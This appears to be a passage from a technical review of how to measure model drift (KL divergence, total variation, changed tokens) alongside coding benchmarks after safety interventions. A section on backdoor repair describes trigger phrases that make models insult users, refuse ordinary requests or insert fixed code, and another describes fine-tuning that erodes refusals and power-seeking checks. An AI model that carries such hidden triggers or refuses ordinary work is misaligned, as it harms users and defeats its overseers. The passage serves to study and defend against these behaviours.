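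Sampling makes the background flip rate much higher. If a model solves a problem in a fraction s of attempts, two attempts have different results with probability 2s(1 − s), which is 18% when s is 0.9 and 50% when s is 0.5. Kübler and colleagues found about 20% flips between runs of the same model at a temperature of only 0.3. A flip rate of 15% from one sampled program per problem may therefore come entirely from sampling, not the intervention. Averaging many samples per problem or using greedy decoding makes the comparison usable.

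Drift measurements have less background noise under teacher forcing, because an early rounding difference cannot change the text that follows. When Felicio ran one uncompressed model with two software routines, the top token differed at 0.20% of 1,024 positions, or about two of them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rerunning the reference model on the same text also gives the noise floor for KL and total variation.

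### Which measure follows changed tokens?

Felicio's study, from October 2026, compares the two measures of drift with each other. It covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations come in nine families, including rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. For each copy, Felicio measured KL, total variation, and the share of positions at which the most likely token changed. (Felicio calls these changes flips too. They are flips of single tokens, not of solved problems.)

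Total variation was close to the share of tokens that changed. The share divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if total variation is 0.04, greedy decoding would choose a different token at roughly 4% of positions. The ratio is near 1 because of how models spread their probabilities, not because the mathematics guarantees it. The bound that Felicio proves would allow several times as many changes.

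KL is harder to interpret than total variation, partly because it grows with the square of a small shift. If the near tie moves from 0.51/0.49 to 0.47/0.53 instead of to 0.49/0.51, total variation doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but KL quadruples from 0.0008 to 0.0032. The number of changed tokens grows in proportion to the shift, and therefore to the square root of KL.

The other reason is that a mean does not show how KL is spread across tokens. Two texts of 100 tokens can each have a mean KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so the square roots add up to 10. In the second, one token has a KL of 1 and the rest have none, so the square roots add up to 1. Far more tokens are likely to change in the first text. Across the models and texts in Felicio's study, the number of changed tokens for a given square root of KL varied fourfold.

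KL is least reliable for ranking how much models changed when the figures come from different papers. Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the two came from different models and texts, KL was lower for the model that had changed more in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. When both were copies of one model, measured on the same text, KL misranked them in only 0.2% of cases. A researcher can therefore safely use KL to rank three safety interventions on the same model and prompts, but comparing a KL of 0.05 in one paper with 0.08 in another shows little about which model changed more.

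Felicio tested code separately and registered predictions in advance. Eight of the models wrote Python solutions to 256 MBPP tasks, and Felicio measured how twelve alterations of each model changed its probabilities on them. The ratio of changed tokens to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. KL still followed a square-root curve, but three more detailed predictions about it each failed for at least half of the models. One was that every family of alterations would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve, and this held for none of the models. That standard was strict, since only 38% of the earlier results would have met it. In an unplanned comparison, the typical deviation was 7.5% for KL and 2.7% for total variation.

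A further registered test used three new models. The ratio on code was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.99 for Granite, so total variation overstated the number of changed tokens by about a tenth in the worse case, which is tolerable for most purposes.

None of the 802 copies were fine-tuned, and Felicio warns that the effect of fine-tuning on the ratio "must be checked, not assumed". Compression disturbs a model in many small, nearly random ways, whereas a safety intervention changes it in a chosen direction and may greatly alter its predictions for a few tokens. Counting the changed tokens directly uses the same run over the same text, so safety researchers can report that count alongside the two measures instead of relying on the conversion.

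### Removing a backdoor without disturbing the rest

Kim and colleagues give the clearest example of drift reported alongside scores after a safety intervention. Their models contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase in the prompt triggers. In their tests, the phrase made a model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request, or insert a fixed line into its code. The reference model here is the backdoored model before repair, and the treated model is the same model after repair.

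Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights and needs no training, but it does need to know the phrase. It first finds b, the direction in which the phrase shifts the model's activations. It then finds four directions connected with refusing harmful requests, which form the columns of a matrix R. In each of the middle and later layers, it changes the weights W that write into the model's activations:

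$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

The vector u is the part of b that does not overlap with the refusal directions. The edited weights can no longer write along b, but their output along the refusal directions is unchanged. A second step corrects the small errors that build up from layer to layer.

Kim and colleagues compared this with plain fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. On Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, they report these averages:

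| | NEEDLE | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor still works | 1.7% | 69.3% |
| Change in capability scores (relative) | −0.5% | +0.8% |
| Change in harmful responses (points, with standard deviation) | +4.0 ± 2.9 | +1.4 ± 12.9 |
| KL on ordinary prompts (nats per token) | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The capability scores cover general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following. By those scores alone, fine-tuning looks slightly beneficial, but it moved the model 18 times as far as NEEDLE did, with a KL divergence of 0.54 compared with 0.03. If every token had two options, a KL of 0.54 would be like shifting their probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to about 0.40 and 0.60, while 0.03 would be like shifting them to 0.81 and 0.19.

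The average change in harmful responses is misleading too. Across six backdoored versions of Gemma, the effect of fine-tuning ranged from a fall of 22.2 points (64.3% to 42.1%) to a rise of 14.8 points (23.1% to 37.9%). The average was a rise of only 1.4 points because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Fine-tuning also failed to remove the backdoor in most cases.

Some of the drift is probably harmless. The 100 training examples came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and Kim and colleagues also used Alpaca prompts to measure KL for the cases that did not involve code. A model that had only picked up the style of Alpaca's answers would show a high KL on those prompts.

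Low drift did not guarantee safety either. NEEDLE's smallest KL on Gemma was 0.008, but harmful responses in that case rose by 9.1 points, more than the 7.7 after fine-tuning. The backdoor in that case made the model refuse requests and may have been suppressing harmful answers, so part of the rise could be a return to normal. Even so, the low KL on ordinary prompts did not reveal the rise.

### The code results separately

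The KL averages in the table correspond to the four cases that did not involve code. For the two backdoors that tampered with code, Kim and colleagues measured KL on 200 coding requests and also ran HumanEval and MBPP. Each cell below gives the results for the two trigger phrases. CROW, another repair method, fine-tunes the model while encouraging neighbouring layers to behave alike.

| Gemma-3-4B | No repair | NEEDLE | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
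|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor still works (%) | 98.5 / 98.5 | 0 / 0 | 98.0 / 95.0 | 2.5 / 0 |
| HumanEval (%) | 61.0 / 59.1 | 62.2 / 59.1 | 61.0 / 59.1 | 50.0 / 51.2 |
| MBPP (%) | 57.4 / 55.8 | 56.8 / 57.0 | 56.0 / 54.2 | 50.4 / 51.2 |
| School mathematics (%) | 75.6 / 75.3 | 75.2 / 74.8 | 66.7 / 68.2 | 49.3 / 50.9 |
| Harmful responses (%) | 23.1 / 23.4 | 24.0 / 23.9 | 37.9 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 50.5 |
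| KL on coding requests (nats) | – | 0.020 / 0.023 | about 0.05 | 0.155 / 0.177 |

Plain fine-tuning left the HumanEval score unchanged in both cases, at 100 and 97 problems solved. MBPP fell by 7 and 8 problems out of 500, which could easily be noise. But the mathematics score fell by 7 to 9 points and harmful responses rose by 12 to 15.

Drift on coding requests was about 0.05 nats, which would have given only a weak warning. That is a tenth of the 0.54 in the headline table, though still more than twice NEEDLE's figure. The model may well have changed much more on general prompts than on code, because the 100 training examples were general instructions, but Kim and colleagues do not report KL on general prompts for these two cases. Measuring drift can only detect changes in the kind of text being measured, so for a code model that also answers questions in conversation, the prompts have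 to include conversation.

The same cases show why KL should be reported separately for text that an intervention targets. When the prompt contained the second phrase, NEEDLE's KL was 0.75 nats, over thirty times its value on ordinary coding requests, because the repaired model no longer produced the tampered code. Fine-tuning's KL on those prompts was 0.04 nats, and the backdoor still worked 95% of the time.

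A small KL doesn't ensure a steady HumanEval score. On Qwen3-4B, the other model in the study, NEEDLE's KL on coding requests was 0.028 for the second phrase, yet HumanEval rose from 61.6% to 68.3%, a net gain of 11 problems, so at least 11 flipped. Over a 100-token program, 0.028 nats per token adds up to almost 3 nats, enough that many programs could change. Kim and colleagues also used different prompts for the two measurements, chat-style requests for KL and plain code completion for HumanEval. Measuring KL on the HumanEval prompts too, and releasing the result for each problem, would show how much of the gain came from programs that the edit had changed.

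## Does drift predict lost ability, and how should the two be read together?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that among versions of a language model fine-tuned on a new task, those that drift furthest from the original also tend to forget the most. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers written in advance, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

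They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for both RL and supervised fine-tuning, so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting in the language models with HumanEval and five other older benchmarks, which cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. RL left performance on these tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it.

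Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on prompts from the new task, with the reference model first. For the language models, a curve that used only KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). This is good enough for a rough ranking, but individual predictions can still be well off. If forgetting had a standard deviation of 6 points across models, the curve would typically miss by about 3 points. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Their curves combine the earlier tasks, so they don't show how well KL predicts a HumanEval score.

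### Why a model might forget less by staying close

Most tasks have many correct answers, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a coding prompt with correct program A 30% of the time, correct program B 10% of the time, and wrong programs otherwise. Let p be the model's current distribution, S the set of correct programs, and q any distribution that produces only correct programs. Then

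$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every q, so the nearest q makes the first term zero. It keeps A and B in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%, and its KL is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. A model that always writes B is just as accurate, but its KL is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use B would push the model towards that solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the nearest solution.

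This proof puts the treated model first in the KL, whereas the forgetting measurements put the reference model first. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also points out this mismatch. In the example, putting the reference model first would make the KL infinite, because the treated model never writes the wrong programs.

To test the link more directly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so this task also had many solutions. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Several measures of change predicted the forgetting, but KL did so best:

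| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, reference model first | 0.96 |
| KL, treated model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Total variation predicts less well than KL here, although Felicio found it better at predicting how many tokens change. The two studies predict different outcomes, and a network with ten possible labels may behave differently from a language model.

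The most persuasive result comes from an experiment that deliberately changed the drift. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the nearest fully correct distribution for each image and drew training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that forgetting depends on the model's final distribution rather than on the training method.

### Is it drift, or whose answers the model learns from?

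Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute this to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself writes during training. They did not use HumanEval.

Many RL methods include a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference to forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for image classification. These results are consistent with a link between drift and forgetting, because RL can keep a model close to the original without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no penalty.

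The two studies are harder to reconcile on whether training on the original model's correct answers limits forgetting. In the digit experiment, the nearest fully correct distribution is the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, and training on samples from it caused the least forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues did nearly the same with language models, fine-tuning them on correct answers that the original model had written, yet these models forgot more than the RL-trained ones. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

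One possible reason is overshooting. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers can make the model favour those exact answers far more strongly than it did when it wrote them. The model would then also have drifted further, so the result would fit both explanations.

The cause matters for safety interventions that involve no training, such as steering and weight editing, which neither study tested. If low drift itself protects a model's abilities, it should also do so under these methods. If the protection comes from training the model on its own answers, drift may be a poor guide to these methods' effects.

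### Safety training and lost reasoning

The closest evidence on safety training comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, separately on each of three sets of about 1,000 safety examples. Its average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, 40.7% or 21.1%, depending on the set.

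Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage occurred because other models had written the training examples, making the text unlike the model's own. They had s1.1-7B rephrase the examples in its own words and repeated the training. On the set that had done the most damage, accuracy fell only to 48.7% with rephrasing, while the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% without it. On another set, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 points.

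They also changed the training data in steps. As the number of original examples rose from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like the original model's, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rephrased examples rose from 0% to 100%. The 16.4% and 29.0% both appear to come from training on 600 original examples, so individual results may be off by about a dozen points.

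Part of the link between drift and lost ability comes from how drift was measured. Xie and colleagues compared the text of the two models' answers rather than their token probabilities, so a treated model that refuses a mathematics problem shows high drift and also gets the answer wrong. They also ran no code benchmark. Still, the gain from rephrasing is good evidence that much of the loss was avoidable.

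With a gentler training method, which adjusts a small number of added weights, the original examples had almost no effect. Accuracy was 58.0%, and the safety score stayed at 38.3%. Rephrased examples raised the safety score to 98.7%, with accuracy at 59.2%.

### Is drift a fair measure of harm?

The case for reporting drift comes largely from model compression, where the aim is to copy the original model. A safety intervention is meant to change the model, so some drift is intended. It therefore makes sense to measure drift on prompts that the intervention should not affect. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) does this for ordinary fine-tuning, measuring KL divergence on the tasks that the model should retain.

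But Shenfeld and colleagues got their R² of 0.71 by measuring drift on prompts from the *new* task, because nobody can list everything a model could already do. If several versions of a secure-coding model are equally secure, drift on security prompts may show which one changed more than it needed to and is therefore most likely to have forgotten something. With a single treated model, there is no other version to compare, so drift on unrelated prompts is easier to interpret.

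A model also drifts when it improves, so only a graded test can show whether a change is for the better. *SAFE-DRIFT* proposes a way to choose training examples that improve one skill while limiting drift on text the researcher wants to protect. In one experiment, the skill was emotional support and the protected text was school mathematics. The model trained on SAFE-DRIFT's selection drifted further on the mathematics text than models trained on three rival methods' selections, with a KL of 0.39 nats compared with 0.32 to 0.37. It also improved the most at mathematics, by 8.4 points compared with 6.5 to 7.2.

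Average drift can be small even when drift on rare inputs is large. Upper percentiles show this only if the sample includes the affected prompts. If those prompts make up one in a thousand requests, a random sample of 200 will contain none of them 82% of the time. Researchers therefore need to deliberately include rare but important kinds of request and report drift for each kind.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in tests of harmful behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets known to cause misbehaviour and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

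No single KL value marks where harm begins. In *SAFE-DRIFT*'s medical experiment, two models with KL of 1.5 and 2.0 nats per token on the protected text showed no loss on the protected tests, while one with 4.2 nats lost 8 points. Yet when Kim and colleagues repaired backdoored models with CROW, the models lost 8 to 11 points on HumanEval with a KL of only about 0.16 nats on coding requests. The models and texts differ, so a limit from one study would be wrong for the other.

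There is a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to help. *SAFE-DRIFT* uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much any outcome's probability can change for a given KL. For a model that samples at temperature 1, it gives

$$|\text{change in pass@1}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{program}}}{2}}$$

where the KL is the average for a whole program. To guarantee a change of at most 5 points, KL must not exceed 0.005 nats per program, or 0.00005 nats per token over 100 tokens. After the NEEDLE repair, Gemma-3-4B had a KL of about 0.02 nats per token on coding requests. Over 100 tokens that is 2 nats, and the limit becomes 100 points, which rules out nothing. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a given KL means for their own model.

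### Calibrating a drift measure

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) shows how to do this, although it measures behaviour instead of KL. One set of questions tests whether a model turns down money, access or influence that its task does not require. Another model classifies the replies, and drift is the change in the percentage it classifies as acceptable.

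Kaplan first measured the noise by having every model answer every question twice. The two results typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers each, some of them subtly harmful. The table gives the change in acceptable replies, in points, relative to a copy fine-tuned on correct answers only:

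| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |

Drift grew steadily with the share of harmful answers when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on, the same models showed almost no drift until the share was very high. At a share of 75%, the data with reasoning on were consistent with a change of at most about 3 points in either direction. A drift figure therefore applies only to the settings used in the test, and researchers should test a code model with the settings its users will have.

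The comparison with a model fine-tuned on correct answers matters because harmless training also causes drift. With reasoning off, training on correct medical advice alone cut the model's refusals of harmful requests by 31 points. Someone who compared the model trained on harmful answers only with the original model would have attributed that drop to the harmful answers.

Kaplan also measured how far the model's activations moved in a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct advice caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift added by harmful answers, but it did not make the model's replies worse. Kaplan calls such readings "sensitive but not specific". KL is probably similar, since it responds to any change in the probabilities.

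On some traits, readings from two training runs with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full effect, while using a different sample of test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. An error bar that covers only the choice of prompts is therefore much too narrow.

A researcher could calibrate KL for a code model in the same way. Rerunning the reference model measures the background noise. Fine-tuning it on harmless code, with the same number of examples and steps as the safety training, shows how much drift ordinary training causes. Fine-tuning more copies on data with increasing shares of subtly broken programs shows how much coding ability the model loses at each level of KL.

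Suppose reruns give a KL of 0.0003 nats, harmless training gives 0.020 to 0.026 depending on the seed, and the safety intervention gives 0.024. The intervention moved the model about as far as harmless training does. If the intervention gives 0.08 instead, the deliberately damaged copies suggest how large a loss to look for. They can't predict the loss exactly, because safety training may do a different kind of damage than broken programs do.

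### HumanEval and KL side by side

*SAFE-DRIFT*, published in November 2026, reports HumanEval and KL for the same models, with three training seeds each, but HumanEval was the training target. The experiment fine-tuned five base models on coding instructions, and some of the selection methods used 28 HumanEval problems to choose the examples. Another 27 problems were used for validation and the remaining 109 for testing. KL was measured on StereoSet, a collection of sentences that test for stereotypes. The HumanEval scores therefore measure how well the models learned to code, not whether a safety intervention preserved their ability.

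The results do show how well each measure separates models. The table compares models trained on a random 15% of the examples with models trained on all of them. The last two columns show each gap divided by the typical standard deviation between seeds.

| Base model | HumanEval, 15% → all (%) | KL, 15% → all (nats) | HumanEval gap, in standard deviations | KL gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
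| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.8 → 32.7 | 0.0049 → 0.0110 | 11 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2 → 24.8 | 0.0031 → 0.0091 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 → 26.9 | 0.0038 → 0.0076 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.0 → 12.3 | 0.0106 → 0.0209 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 18.0 → 18.5 | 0.0097 → 0.0122 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The paper labels these HumanEval figures as scores, but elsewhere it labels very similar figures as gains over the base model. The gaps between them are the same under either label. Three seeds give only a rough standard deviation, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

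KL separated the two kinds of training more clearly than HumanEval did in all five models. For OLMo-2-7B, using all the examples doubled the KL but changed the HumanEval figure by only 0.7 points. Someone looking only at HumanEval would have had no reason to prefer either model.

HumanEval scores sometimes differed where KL did not. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SAFE-DRIFT's selection and a rival method called Prismatic Synthesis both had a KL of 0.0044 nats, but they scored 28.3% and 16.5% on HumanEval. The KL was measured on sentences about stereotypes, so it can't show how much a model has learned about Python.

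KL and a graded test can rank two methods differently even on the same kind of text. On OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT's selection changed the StereoSet score by 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a random selection, but its KL on StereoSet was higher, at 0.0127 nats compared with 0.0106. The difference in scores is within the variation between seeds, so the two methods may have preserved this behaviour equally well.

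### The four combinations of score and drift

In the table below, a score "held" if the treated model passed a non-inferiority test against a margin fixed in advance. If the model failed that test but its score did not drop significantly, the score belongs in neither row, and the next step is to test the model on more problems. Drift on unrelated text is "small" if it is no larger than harmless training of the same size would cause, both on average and in the upper percentiles.

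| Score | Drift on unrelated text | What this supports | What else could explain it | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Small | The model kept its ability on the kinds of text tested | The intervention did very little, or the damage lies elsewhere | Check that the intervention worked, then test tasks close to its target |
| Held | Large | The model changed in ways the benchmarks do not show | A new writing style, or an improvement | Grade the kinds of prompt with the most drift |
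| Fell | Small | The loss is narrow | A format problem, or small changes at decisive tokens | Read the programs that flipped and measure drift on the benchmark prompts |
| Fell | Large | The damage is broad | The model refuses more often, or changed its format everywhere | Count refusals, repair the format and regrade |

**Stable scores with small drift** are the most reassuring combination, but an intervention that did nothing would also produce them. The gentler training by Xie and colleagues on the original examples probably fits this case, since it preserved accuracy without making the model safer. If the intervention did work, a hidden loss is most likely close to its target, for example in database code after security training.

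**Coding scores can hold while drift is large.** For example, plain fine-tuning of the backdoored Gemma models left their HumanEval scores unchanged but lowered their mathematics scores. A model that had only learned to write shorter explanations could show a similar amount of drift. Reading the answers to the 20 or so prompts with the most drift should give a first idea of which has happened. Graded tests of those kinds of prompt can then show whether the model lost any ability.

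**The benchmark score can fall while drift on unrelated text is small** if that text contains little code, so the natural next step is to measure KL on the benchmark prompts. If it is high, the intervention has changed how the model writes short functions. If it is low, small changes may still have been enough to lower the score, as in the simplified 100-token program.

A lower score with large drift can mean that the model has lost general ability or that it now refuses most requests. If neither refusals nor format explains the fall, the researcher can check the copy trained on harmless code. If that copy's score also fell, the cause is probably the training set-up, such as too high a learning rate. If its score held, the safety examples or the method itself caused the fall, and the researcher can try a weaker version of the intervention.
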